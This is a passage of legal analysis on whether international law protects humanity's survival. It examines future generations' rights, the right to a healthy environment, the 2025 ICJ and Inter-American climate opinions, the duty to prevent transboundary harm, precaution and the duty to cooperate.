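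The Court's phrase about trustees may mislead readers used to private law, where a beneficiary can sue a trustee. When the General Assembly asked about the legal consequences for future generations, the Court replied that these depend on the particular treaties and other instruments that give people rights.

### Whether people not yet born can hold rights

*Governing the Rule Space* (2026), a paper on the regulation of quantum technologies, frames the dispute as whether people who do not yet exist have rights that somebody can enforce now, or will have rights only once they exist, and then only to the resources that are left.

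Lawyers can hold that present conduct may violate future rights without claiming that the unborn hold rights today. If someone buries a bomb under a school with a timer set for a hundred years, the children it kills will have a right to life when it explodes, even though none of them was alive when the bomber acted. This makes it hard to accept the second view, which implies that a government wrongs nobody by exhausting a resource today because the people who would have wanted it do not yet exist to hold a right.

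The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a harder objection in 1984. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries of heavy coal use, the people alive would be different individuals from those who would have lived under a cleaner policy. They can hardly complain that coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. One answer is that a person whose water is poisoned has had a right violated, even if no better life was available to that person. The lawyer Edith Brown Weiss defended another answer, that the rights belong to generations as groups, whichever individuals make them up.

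Neither answer helps much with extinction. The Maastricht experts define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist", and state that nothing in the principles gives embryos or fetuses a right to be born. If everybody dies, no future generation will exist to have its rights violated. Oddly, a disaster that leaves a few thousand descendants in misery would violate many future rights, while one that leaves no descendants would violate none. The physicist Adrian Kent noticed a similar difficulty in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, on the risks of physics experiments, where he asked "a cost to whom?" if the loss of all future lives is a separate cost.

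The difficulty matters less if states can have duties concerning future people without owing those duties to them. National law has many such duties. In England a charitable trust needs no identifiable beneficiary, and the Attorney General can enforce it. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2021 that the constitution obliges the state to protect the climate for future generations, but that unborn people do not yet hold fundamental rights. Young people won part of the case because the climate law threatened to leave drastic emissions cuts for their later years. In 1993, by contrast, the Philippine Supreme Court let children sue over logging on behalf of unborn generations.

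International law mostly follows the German pattern. Parties to the climate convention owe their obligations to one another, even though much of the benefit will go to people who are not yet born. States could likewise take on a duty to prevent human extinction without first settling who holds the right, but they would have to agree to that duty or accept it as custom.

### How far humanity's right to survive is law

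No treaty gives humanity a right to survive. The declarations of 1997 and 2024 show that governments care about future generations, but also that they prefer "should" and "interests" to binding duties and rights. A general principle is the most promising route, since any legal order needs living people. Shahabuddeen's dissent in 1996 relied on similar reasoning. This is a good reason to interpret existing rules so that they do not permit extinction, but a weaker basis for a claim by humanity against a state that fails to act. Courts may go further. In 2025 the Inter-American Court gave *jus cogens* rank to a ban on irreversible damage to the ecosystems that support life, but the ban concerns human conduct and would not cover an asteroid.

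A right of humanity would also add less than it might seem to, because an impact that killed everybody would kill some eight billion people who already have a right to life. A right of humanity would add something if humanity ended without mass killing, for example because a pollutant made everyone infertile, or if a government gave too little weight to the loss of all later generations. It would not cover smaller impacts, which humanity would survive, so a duty to help with those would have to come from the law on what states owe one another.

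## The right to a healthy environment compared with a right to survival

In 2002 Seamone worried that the newer right to a good environment was drawing lawyers' attention away from the right to survival. His right to survival covered only the bare essentials of air, water, food and shelter, and he considered it binding because governments had enforced it for centuries. The environmental right, whose supporters variously called for a decent, healthful, ecologically balanced or safe environment, extended to a person's physical, psychological and spiritual well-being. Seamone counted it among the "impotent rights" that states had only recently recognised.

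Seamone thought that confusing the two rights did practical harm. A lawyer who defends survival as part of a right to a healthy environment concedes that the right is new and that states will accept it as custom only gradually, so until then it is at best soft law. Seamone also cited an objection, recorded by the jurist Louis Sohn, that humanity had survived for many centuries without such rights, and that they were vague and unlikely to be implemented in the foreseeable future.

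Since then states have accepted far more of the environmental right than this objection predicted. Seamone's right to survival has gained no comparable support.

### Treaties, constitutions and a General Assembly vote

A right to the environment entered international debate in 1968, when the UN General Assembly warned that technological change could threaten basic rights. African states were the first to put it in a binding human rights treaty, the African Charter of 1981, whose Article 24 gives all peoples the right to a "general satisfactory environment favourable to their development". The San Salvador Protocol of 1988, which most Latin American states have joined, gives everyone a right to live in a healthy environment, and the Arab Charter on Human Rights of 2004 includes a right to a safe environment. The European Convention on Human Rights has no such article, so the applicants in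 the Swiss heatwave case had to rely on other rights.

National law has moved faster. Seamone's 2002 survey covered just over twenty countries whose constitutions protected the environment. In 2025 the International Court of Justice cited a UN count of more than 100 states with the right in their constitutions or legislation. The two figures are not quite comparable because the second includes ordinary statutes, but national recognition of the right is clearly widespread.

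On 28 July 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 76/300, *The human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment* (2022), by 161 votes to none. Eight states abstained, including China, Russia, Iran and Ethiopia, and 24 did not vote. OpenGlobalRights' *The end of the beginning* reports that several delegations, including Pakistan and Russia, insisted before the vote that the text was a political declaration and did not give the right legal recognition. They added that states had no shared understanding of the right's content and scope, much the same complaint Sohn had recorded.

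They had a point about content, because the resolution does not define a clean, healthy or sustainable environment. According to IISD's *UNGA recognizes human right to clean healthy and sustainable environment*, it describes the right as "related to other rights and existing international law" and refers states to the environmental treaties they have already made. The resolution is more specific about what interferes with the right. The Business Standard's *UN declares access to clean and healthy environment a universal human right* lists climate change, unsustainable use of natural resources, pollution, mishandled chemicals and waste, and the resulting loss of biodiversity. People cause, or at least now drive, all of these.

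The vote is good evidence that governments approve of the right but weaker evidence that they consider themselves legally bound by it. The constitutional clauses have a similar weakness, because a state can promise its citizens clean air without accepting an obligation under international law to provide it.

### The International Court of Justice's cautious answer

The Court had an opportunity to settle the right's status in its climate opinion because several participants had raised the question. Before the ruling, Astrid Puentes Riaño, the UN special rapporteur on the right, had explained that if the right were customary, every state would have to protect it, regardless of its own laws or the treaties it had joined.

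The International Court of Justice called resolution 76/300 "evidence of the acceptance of this right", but it did not declare the right to a healthy environment customary. It reasoned instead from rights that states had already accepted. People cannot fully enjoy the rights to life, health and an adequate standard of living without a healthy environment. The judges found it difficult to see how states could meet their treaty obligations to guarantee those rights without protecting the environment. They therefore held that the environmental right is "inherent in the enjoyment of other human rights".

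In an article on the opinion, Olowa calls this a derivative framing and points to separate opinions by judges willing to affirm the right's customary status. In Olowa's view, the Court left it to states and other courts to consolidate the right.

Whether the right to a healthy environment derives from treaties or from customary law probably makes little difference to what a government owes its own population. Every UN member has joined at least one treaty that protects life, so each already has an obligation from which the environmental right can be derived. The source matters more across borders, because a right derived from a treaty presumably covers only the people the treaty covers, mostly those within the state's jurisdiction. The judges noted that human rights treaties and customary law have distinct scopes, but they did not say how far a customary right would extend.

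The Court's reasoning also undermines Seamone's ranking of the two rights, in which survival is the foundation of all other rights and the environment is a modern addition. The Court considers a healthy environment a precondition for life and for access to water, food and housing, which are nearly the same essentials that Seamone lists.

### The right to a healthy climate

The Inter-American judges went further in an opinion that Chile and Colombia had requested, which they adopted in May 2025 and published on 3 July, less than three weeks before the International Court of Justice gave its own. The official summary of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) places the right to a healthy environment under Article 26 of the American Convention on Human Rights, which commits states to progressive economic and social development. The choice of treaty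 matters in practice because the San Salvador Protocol names the right expressly but lets individuals bring complaints only about trade unions and education.

The judges derived from this right a separate right to a healthy climate, meaning a climate free from human interference that is dangerous to people and nature. They acknowledged that natural climate variation also poses risks, but the definition excludes those risks. They made the right independent so that people could insist on specific climate duties without relying on the rest of environmental law.

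The right to a healthy climate has an individual and a collective side. A state violates the individual side when its failure to protect the climate also directly violates a particular person's rights. The collective side belongs to present and future generations together, and the judges described humanity as "a legal and moral community that endures over time". This collective right is closer to a right of humanity than anything in the UNESCO or UN declarations on future generations. But it protects only the climate that humanity depends on, and does not guarantee humanity's survival against every danger.

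The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also applied its broad view of jurisdiction to climate damage, although European judges had rejected that view for climate change. A farmer in Honduras who lost a harvest to drought could therefore have a claim against a foreign state, but would still have to prove a causal link between that state's emissions and the loss.

Judges in the region are already using the opinion. Under a doctrine called conventionality control, national authorities must apply the American Convention as the regional court interprets it, and many states extend this to advisory opinions. *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025) describes a case about a coal mine and power station at Candiota in southern Brazil. In August 2025 a federal court suspended the operating licences until the authorities took climate effects into account,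 including emissions from burning the coal. That decision is under appeal. In June 2026 Costa Rica's constitutional judges gave the government eighteen months to add climate risks to its rules on environmental assessment.

### A ban that no state may set aside

The Inter-American Court also held, by four votes to three, that the ban on massive and irreversible damage to the environment is *jus cogens*. Hunter and colleagues note that no international court had given an environmental obligation this rank before.

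The majority began with the peremptory rules that already protect people, which are of no use if people cannot live on Earth. If states were free to irreversibly upset the natural balance that keeps the planet habitable, they could defeat these rules without formally breaking them. The judges relied on the principle of effectiveness, under which courts interpret rights so that they achieve their purpose. They concluded that the obligation to preserve this balance must also be peremptory, and that all states must cooperate to end conduct that violates it.

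Shahabuddeen had reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons in 1996, and Seamone had made a looser version of the argument about survival. The argument explains well why the law should contain such a ban. It is less convincing as evidence that the law already does, because a peremptory rule can depend on something that is not itself peremptory. For example, a state can hardly prevent torture without trained police and functioning courts, but nobody thinks that underfunding the courts breaches *jus cogens*.

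The dissenting judges argued that states had never accepted the ban as a rule from which they may not depart, which the International Law Commission's test requires. Patricia Pérez Goldberg called the majority's conclusion "an argumental leap of faith". In reply, three judges in the majority cited environmental treaties and declarations since 1972 and the broad support for the Paris Agreement. These show that states accept duties to protect the environment, but not that they regard the duties as absolute. Verónica Gómez, who cast the fourth vote, conceded that states had not explicitly prohibited conduct that threatens the planet's habitability, and wrote that the majority had used *jus cogens* to make up for this omission. That reasoning is difficult to reconcile with a test that depends on what states have accepted.

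The court's president, Nancy Hernández López, objected that environmental law works by weighing interests against each other, whereas the bans on torture and genocide allow no weighing. This objection is less convincing, because the majority's ban covers only massive and irreversible damage, and the law can forbid weighing above a threshold while allowing it below. Police may use reasonable force to arrest a suspect, for example, but may never torture him. She added, more convincingly, that a duty may be owed *erga omnes* without being *jus cogens*. The International Court of Justice recognised climate duties as *erga omnes* but did not declare them *jus cogens*.

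If other courts adopt the ban, it could cover more than greenhouse gases. A nuclear war that put enough soot into the atmosphere to ruin harvests for years might violate it, although lawyers would argue over whether the damage was irreversible.

### How the two rights compare

The table sets the environmental right beside the individual's right to survival as Seamone defined it.

| | Right to survival | Right to a healthy environment |
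|---|---|---|
| Holder | Individuals | Individuals; peoples under the African Charter; in the Americas, also present and future generations together |
| Content | Air, water, food and shelter | A clean, healthy and sustainable environment; in the Americas, also a healthy climate |
| Threshold of harm | Loss of the bare essentials | Environmental damage that impairs health or well-being; in the Americas, serious damage to nature even without proven risk to a person |
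| Cause | Natural or human | Human in nearly all texts and cases |
| Source | A claimed general principle of law | Regional treaties, national law, and inference from other human rights |
| Recognition | No general recognition under this name; a treaty protects the survival of children | Very wide, but its customary status is unsettled |

Suppose fumes from a metal smelter shorten the lives of people in a nearby town by three years on average. Nobody suffocates, and most of the victims die of heart and lung diseases that also kill people elsewhere. On a strict reading, Seamone's right to survival does not help them, because they still have air to breathe. He kept his list short so that it would apply to every society, but as a result it misses harm that kills slowly.

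The right to a healthy environment fits cases like that of La Oroya, an Andean town polluted by a smelter complex, well. In 2023 the Inter-American Court held Peru responsible for the pollution and recognised a right to clean air and water as part of the right to a healthy environment. The Court regards forests, rivers and seas as protected even without evidence of risk to any individual, so a resident can complain about the state of the air without proving that it made her ill. Her right to life may also apply if the danger is foreseeable, but the connection to her own death or illness matters more in a claim under that right.

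The right to a healthy environment is easier to invoke than a right to survival, but also easier to outweigh. If a polluting smelter employs half a town, the government may be allowed to keep it open with better filters and accept some remaining pollution. A right to survival, which protects only the bare essentials, would leave much less room for such a compromise. Whether a resident can invoke the environmental right also depends on where she lives. Outside the regions whose treaties contain it, she would need a clause in her own country's law, or would have to persuade a judge to follow the International Court of Justice in deriving it from the rights to life and health.

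If an asteroid were on course for a city, Seamone's right would clearly apply, because the residents would stand to lose everything on his list and the right does not depend on the cause of the loss. But states have not accepted such a right, and even if they had, it would not by itself bind a foreign government that had a rocket capable of deflecting the asteroid.

The right to a healthy environment is better recognised than a right to survival, but it fits an asteroid impact poorly. An impact would destroy a healthy environment, and a lawyer could try to invoke Article 24 of the African Charter, which does not specify what must have caused the damage. However, resolution 76/300 lists harms that come from human activity, the right to a healthy climate covers only human interference, and the *jus cogens* ban concerns only human conduct. The Inter-American judges' reasoning also applies to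 asteroids, since a sufficiently large one would make the Earth uninhabitable as surely as runaway warming and would defeat the peremptory rules as completely. But the judges derived only a duty not to cause such damage. A duty to prevent natural damage would have raised questions that their argument leaves open, such as which state must act and who pays.

Some parts of the environmental right would still help the city. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights requires states to publish accurate and timely information about climate dangers and to run early warning systems. The court wrote this for the climate emergency, but people need information about any danger, so residents could reasonably ask their government for its latest predictions of the impact. After the impact, the duty the court places on states to restore damaged ecosystems might also apply.

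The opinion's passage on cooperation is potentially more important. The judges said that the duty to cooperate on environmental matters is not limited to cross-border harm, and is especially relevant when states face problems that require collective solutions. An asteroid is such a problem, but whether it is an environmental one is open to argument, and the judges were considering only human-caused climate change.

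### The African Court's pending opinion

The African Charter is unusual in giving peoples both a right to existence, in Article 20, and a right to a satisfactory environment, in Article 24, so the African Court is better placed than any other to explain how the two relate. Its climate opinion was still pending in mid-November 2026, when allAfrica reported that about 117 organisations and states had filed submissions. The court is considering public hearings in each region of Africa, and it has never held regional hearings before. Many of those involved hope it will issue the opinion before the UN climate conference in Ethiopia in November 2027.

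Many of the submissions are about reparations, and others concern what governments owe their own people. *Africa's Climate Crisis Is a Legal Crisis Too* (Moosa Wadiwala and Field) describes a brief in which the Mandela Institute argues that a stable climate is necessary for the Charter's rights to development and to a healthy environment, and for peoples' control over their natural resources. The institute asks the judges to recognise a legal duty to prevent serious damage to the climate.

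The judges may also have to consider dangers with both natural and human causes. Droughts struck the Sahel long before industrial emissions, and warming can make them worse. If the court relies only on Article 24 and the case law on human interference, a government might argue that it must protect a herding people only from the part of a drought that humans caused, even though nobody can separate that part in practice. Article 20 protects a people's existence without mentioning causes, so the judges could rely on it to reject that argument.

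## The duty to prevent harm to other states

Human rights give people claims mainly against the government that has authority over them, whereas states owe the duty of prevention to one another. Each state must take care that activities on its territory, or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, do not cause significant harm to other states or to shared areas such as the high seas. The duty is part of customary law, so it binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. In the climate proceedings at the International Court of Justice, governments generally agreed that the duty exists, although some denied that it covers greenhouse gases.

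### From a smelter to the climate

Fumes from a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted for years down the Columbia valley and across the United States border, about seven miles away. Under a 1935 treaty, reprinted in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), Canada paid $350,000 for damage done before 1932, and the two governments left the remaining questions to three arbitrators. The arbitrators awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941, according to *Judicial Decisions Involving Questions of International Law* (1941), they found no further damage but ordered the smelter to cause none in future and to operate under a system of controls. They held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing.

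The Trail Smelter award is a slightly awkward precedent, because Canada had accepted responsibility in advance and the treaty required the arbitrators to apply American law as well as international law. But the award held a government responsible for a private company's smoke, and it addressed future harm.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Strait. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). In the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, without establishing who had laid the mines. The court reasoned that Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the minelaying, and that it should therefore have warned the ships. The court wrote that a state must not knowingly let anyone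 use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

Each of these disputes had one identifiable victim. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court held that states must also ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the environment "of areas beyond national control". This did not decide whether using the weapons was lawful, since the Court found no specific ban on them in environmental law, but it gave later courts a general statement of the duty that they could cite.

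In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court applied the duty to an ordinary industrial project. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river that separates it from Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had breached a river treaty by authorising them before properly informing Argentina, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution by the only mill that opened, which continued to operate. The Court also held that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to keep activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant damage to another state's environment.

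In the 2025 climate proceedings, some governments argued that the duty covers only direct harm across a border, and not climate change, which results from the emissions of all states over time. The Court disagreed. It read its 1996 formula as showing that the duty extends to global concerns, and held that a risk of significant harm can arise from the acts of many states together, even if nobody can identify one state's share. The 1996 formula supports the extension to shared areas better than the extension to shared causes, because one state's nuclear test can pollute the high seas on its own. But if the duty did not cover shared causes, each government could freely contribute to a disaster as long as enough others did too. Tracing a particular loss to a particular state is a separate problem, which matters mainly for compensation.

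### Probability and severity

The fullest statement of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Their former rapporteur, Pemmaraju (2023), recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly merely "took note" of them. States had concluded no treaty based on the articles by 2015, according to the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015). The articles therefore bind states only so far as they reflect customary law. In 2025 the Court relied on the commentary for the standard of care but did not endorse the articles as a whole.

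The duty applies when an activity carries a risk of significant harm. The Commission takes "significant" to mean more than detectable, but not necessarily serious or substantial. The harm must have a real and measurable effect on something like health, industry, property or farming in another state. Risk is judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so an activity can be risky even if the people running it underestimate or never notice the danger. For the same reason, an accident does not by itself prove that the activity was risky.

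Under the articles, risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm. They expressly include both "a high probability of causing significant transboundary harm" and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The Commission explains that these define a spectrum, and that activities with a very low probability of causing merely significant harm fall outside it. The low-probability end includes what the Commission calls ultrahazardous activities, whose dangers rarely materialise but can be grave when they do.

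Suppose one state licenses a chemical plant near its border, and the plant has a 1 percent chance over its lifetime of an accident that kills 10,000 people in the neighboring country. Another state licenses a laboratory that modifies viruses, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of an escape that kills a billion people worldwide. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths for the plant and 0.00001 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000 for the laboratory. The laboratory's expected death toll is a hundred times higher, even though its disaster is a thousand times less likely.

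The articles cover both. The laboratory's 1 percent chance of causing 10,000 deaths almost exactly fits the Commission's description of a low probability of disastrous harm.

However, the articles do not require states to multiply probability by magnitude. The Commission refers to the "combined effect" of the two, but sets no figure for either and calls the threshold partly a value judgement, which may change over time. It had practical reasons to avoid a formula. The probability of a disaster that has never happened is usually an educated guess, and two governments could disagree indefinitely over whether it was one in a hundred thousand or one in ten million. Governments also weigh the danger against jobs, medicines or electricity, and there is no agreed way to measure these against lives. The calculation affects the law only loosely, through the rule that care must increase with the harm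 to be avoided. Under that rule, the laboratory should face stricter controls than the plant, but the law does not specify how much stricter.

An official who treats a probability of 1 in 100,000 as practically zero has misread the articles, but they contain no number that would prove it. They also leave open whether a probability can be so small that even a disastrous outcome falls outside the duty. The leading cases do not settle either point because they concerned dangers that already existed, such as a smelter's fumes, mines that had been laid and a warming climate.

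The low-probability rule has some support beyond the Commission. The Court held in 2025 that probability or foreseeability must be assessed together with severity, and that states must consider the long-term risks of present activities. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) repeats the Commission's formula, including a "low probability of disastrous impacts", for the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. However, the Institute is a private association of senior lawyers, and its resolution is partly aimed at the "progressive development" of the rules.

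### Assessing, licensing and telling the neighbours

A government cannot avoid the duty by remaining ignorant of the risks. According to the Commission, it must continually take steps to identify dangerous activities under its jurisdiction. Before it authorises one, someone must assess the possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states. The operator usually carries out the assessment, but a public authority should evaluate it, and the government is then responsible for the conclusions.

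In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project could do significant harm across a border. In 2025 the Court treated this as one application of a wider rule that states must assess environmental risks. Customary law does not specify what the assessment must contain, so each state decides that in its own law. A government can therefore commission a superficial report, although one that entirely ignored victims in other states would probably not qualify.

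Companies run most hazardous activities, but under the articles the state must require a permit, set its conditions, monitor the operator and, where necessary, withdraw the permit if the operator breaks those conditions. The 2025 opinion adds that the state must also exercise "adequate vigilance" to make its laws work. In 1986, for example, a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel released pesticides into the Rhine, killing fish far downstream. Switzerland acknowledged in its dispute with Germany that it had failed to regulate the industry with due diligence.

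If the assessment shows a risk, the state must notify the countries likely to suffer, pass on the technical information and wait up to six months for their reply before it decides. It may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, but must still share as much as it can, which in the Commission's view includes the type and extent of the possible harm. A country that suspects a danger but has received no notice can ask for an assessment if it gives reasons. If the two states then consult, the country that asked for the assessment can also request that the other reduce the risk in the meantime and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

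The consultations must be genuine, but the threatened states have no veto. If the talks fail, the state that hosts the activity may go ahead, but it must take the others' interests into account. The Commission feared that a neighbour could otherwise block a useful project by negotiating in bad faith. This rule is sensible for a dam or a pulp mill, where the host bears much of the risk and gets most of the benefit. It is much harder to defend for the laboratory, because nearly all of the billion deaths would occur in countries that could not veto it. Nothing in the articles suggests that some activities are too dangerous to permit at all. The articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, and a breach of the duty of prevention does not make the activity itself unlawful. Opponents of the laboratory would have to argue that refusing the permit is the only "appropriate"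 measure.

A possible pandemic also raises the question of whom to notify. The Commission expected most cases to involve a few states, which would exchange information directly. The Institute's resolution is a better model, since it requires a state to notify all others when an activity puts the shared environment at risk.

### How much care is enough

The arbitrators in the *Alabama* case of 1872 had to decide how much care a state must take to prevent harm to another. During the American Civil War, Britain was neutral but failed to stop a British shipyard from supplying the Confederacy with a warship, the *Alabama*. Britain argued that due diligence meant "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The United States argued that diligence should be proportionate to the stakes and to the power of the state. The arbitrators leaned towards the American view and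 noted that a state may have to change its laws if they are too weak.

The modern standard is similar. The International Law Commission asks for the care expected of "a good Government", with stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement for ultrahazardous activities. A state must also keep up with science, since a procedure that was adequate when it issued a permit may later become inadequate. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a dispute about dams on the Danube, the Court therefore told the parties to "look afresh" at the environmental effects of a power plant that was already running.

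A state's means also affect what the duty requires of it. In 2025 the Court held that a state that cannot obtain or properly act on the relevant science may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. But limited means do not excuse a state from the duty altogether, and its obligations grow as it develops.

This is fair for greenhouse gases, where poor countries have contributed least to the problem. It works less well for laboratories, because a virus that escapes in a poor country spreads just as fast as one that escapes in a rich country. The Commission expects every government, whatever its resources, to monitor hazardous activities on its territory. One could reasonably infer that a state which cannot supervise an ultrahazardous activity should not authorise it, but neither the Commission nor the Court has said so.

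Cost can also weaken the standard. The Commission lists the activity's economic viability among the factors for states to weigh in their consultations, and comments that prevention should not be so expensive as to make the activity unviable. Read literally, this would exempt a marginally profitable laboratory from the precautions that its danger calls for. But the Commission assigns no fixed weight to any factor, so a state could answer that the scale of the possible harm outweighs the laboratory's profits.

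### Precaution when the odds are unknown

Applying the figure of 1 in 100,000 requires an estimate of the risk. One group of scientists might put it at one in a thousand and another at one in a billion, and a government might take the disagreement as a reason to wait. The precautionary approach is meant to prevent this. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration of 1992, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

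Lawyers have argued for decades about whether precaution is a binding rule. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is soft law, although the 1992 climate convention, a binding treaty, contains a similar clause. In a trade dispute over hormone-treated beef, the European Communities maintained that precaution was already customary law, while the United States called it an approach, not a legal principle. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to settle the matter in 1998. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might help to interpret the river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but refused to reverse the burden of proof, so Argentina still had to prove its case.

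In its 2025 opinion, the Court uses the phrase "precautionary approach or principle" throughout, which avoids taking sides on the name. It lists precaution among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules, not as a separate duty that a state can breach. But it also agrees with a 2011 opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that precaution is "an integral part" of due diligence, and that a state fails to meet the standard if it disregards plausible indications of a risk. The dispute over precaution's status therefore has little practical importance for activities that threaten other states' environment. A government that ignored credible warnings about the laboratory because the experts disagreed would breach the duty of prevention, whether or not precaution is a separate customary rule.

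Precaution calls for cost-effective measures within a state's capabilities when there are plausible indications of a serious or irreversible threat. For the laboratory, these might include better containment, independent inspection and use of a less dangerous strain for the same research. Precaution is less demanding than its critics sometimes suggest, since it requires neither proof that an activity is safe nor a ban on anything that might go wrong.

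### Natural events and harm that is not physical

The duty covers activities, not natural events as such, but a natural event can matter when it affects a human activity. In the Commission's example, an earthquake damages a safe reservoir, and continuing to operate it becomes an activity that involves risk.

The 2001 articles also limit the duty to cooperate to the state where the activity takes place and the states likely to suffer from it. The Commission encourages other states that could contribute to do so, but adds that the articles impose "no legal obligations" on them. A third country with the best virologists in the world would therefore owe the laboratory's neighbours nothing under these articles. Any duty to help them would have to come from the wider customary duty to cooperate.

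The 2001 articles are also limited to harm through physical consequences. The Commission adopted this restriction to keep out monetary and socio-economic policy, so the articles do not cover the harm a central bank does to a neighbouring state's exports by devaluing its own currency. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger of an accidental explosion because it comes from the explosives themselves. They do not cover the danger that the government will fire the weapons at somebody, because that would require a further decision.

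Customary law may cover more kinds of harm than the 2001 articles. The duty in *Corfu Channel* concerned acts contrary to the rights of other states, whatever form the harm takes, though the case itself was about mines. In recent decisions, however, the Court has usually described the duty more narrowly, as one to prevent harm to the environment. Even that description could cover a virus that kills people without damaging forests or rivers, because the Court wrote in 1996 that the environment represents "the very health of human beings, including generations unborn". *Trail Smelter* and the 2001 articles both protect persons as well as property. It is less clear whether the duty covers harm transmitted only as information, which matters for artificial intelligence.

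### How a court could tell whether a state has complied

It is difficult to judge whether a state has met an obligation of conduct, because neither a disaster nor its absence proves how careful the state was. In 2025 the Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" and said that courts should determine objectively what it requires, but it did not supply a method for doing so. Judges and scholars have been arguing since then about what method to use.

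A court could set a numerical emissions target, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in *Urgenda* when it required emissions to be 25 percent below their 1990 level by 2020. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, reports that few courts have followed this example, mostly because they thought choosing a target exceeded a judge's role or competence. In a declaration attached to the 2025 opinion, Judge Georg Nolte also rejected deriving fixed quantities from custom alone, because judges would then be making climate policy.

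A state's conduct can also be measured against the climate treaties. The Court said that a state which complies with them fully and in good faith "substantially complies" with custom too, or at least that its compliance suggests this. A state outside the treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies are adequate. Four judges, Hilary Charlesworth, Leonardo Brant, Sarah Cleveland and Bogdan Aurescu, warned against treating treaty compliance as automatically sufficient. Mayer thinks whether it is sufficient depends on how much the Paris Agreement demands. If the agreement already requires each party to set a plan with the highest ambition it can manage, as the Court held, then a state that really complies has probably met the customary standard as well.

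Mayer reads the opinion as hinting at indicia, or signs of diligence. A careful government could be expected to have a long-term strategy, intermediate targets, policies that fit those targets and a requirement to assess major projects. If it repeatedly fails to take such steps, a court could presume that it is not exercising due diligence and require it to prove otherwise. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in the Swiss heatwave case, where it inferred a violation from "critical lacunae" in Switzerland's climate policy. On this approach, a new oil licence or a fossil fuel subsidy would count against a state without being a breach in itself. Cleveland and Dalveer Bhandari were stricter and found it unimaginable that states could meet the duty without phasing out fossil fuels.

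Judges can check the indicia without designing an energy system. But the indicia measure a government largely against its own plans, so a state with modest targets and consistent policies may look more diligent than one that aims high and falls short. Mayer accepts that the choice and weight of the indicia remain open.

The method would be harder to apply to dangers other than climate change. Climate law has targets, regular reports and an agreed body of science, but a court would have no comparable standards for judging the virus laboratory. It could still ask whether the government had assessed the risk, inspected the building, warned other countries and answered their objections. *Pulp Mills* shows that a state can fail to meet such requirements even when nobody has proved any pollution. But a government could meet them all and still permit the laboratory, and the court would then have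 to decide whether a careful state could accept a 1-in-100,000 chance of a billion deaths.

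## The duty to cooperate, and the treaties that spell it out

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention do not require a country with excellent virologists but no dangerous laboratory to help the victims of a virus that escapes elsewhere. Any legal duty to help them would have to come from a more general rule that states must cooperate with one another. The UN Charter has contained such a rule in some form since 1945, but for most of that time lawyers could say little about what it required.

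### From a pledge to a rule of custom

Article 1 of the UN Charter lists cooperation in solving international problems "of an economic, social, cultural, or humanitarian character" among the organisation's purposes. Article 55 commits the UN to promoting solutions to economic, social and health problems, among others, and in Article 56 all members pledge "joint and separate action" in cooperation with the UN to achieve this. These words could cover most global catastrophes, since an epidemic is a health problem and a famine after a volcanic eruption is a humanitarian one. But they are too general to demand much. Members promise to work with the UN, not to help any particular state, and a government that paid its dues and sent delegates to meetings could plausibly claim to have kept the promise.

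The General Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 restated the pledge as a duty that states owe one another whatever their political and economic systems. Under the declaration, states "shall" cooperate to keep the peace and promote human rights but only "should" cooperate in science and technology, which would include much of the work on asteroids or new viruses. The declaration is soft law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice accepted it as evidence of what states regard as law, but that case was about the ban on force, which states had already accepted in the Charter.

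A dispute over a nuclear fuel plant gave the duty more content. In 2001 the United Kingdom approved a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the plant from opening. In its *MOX Plant* order of 3 December 2001, the tribunal declined because it saw no urgent need to act in the short time before another panel could take over the case. But it ordered the two governments to consult at once, exchange information about the risks to the Irish Sea, monitor those risks and, as appropriate, devise measures against pollution. It called the duty to cooperate a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution, under both the law of the sea treaty and general international law. The United Kingdom started up the plant later that month.

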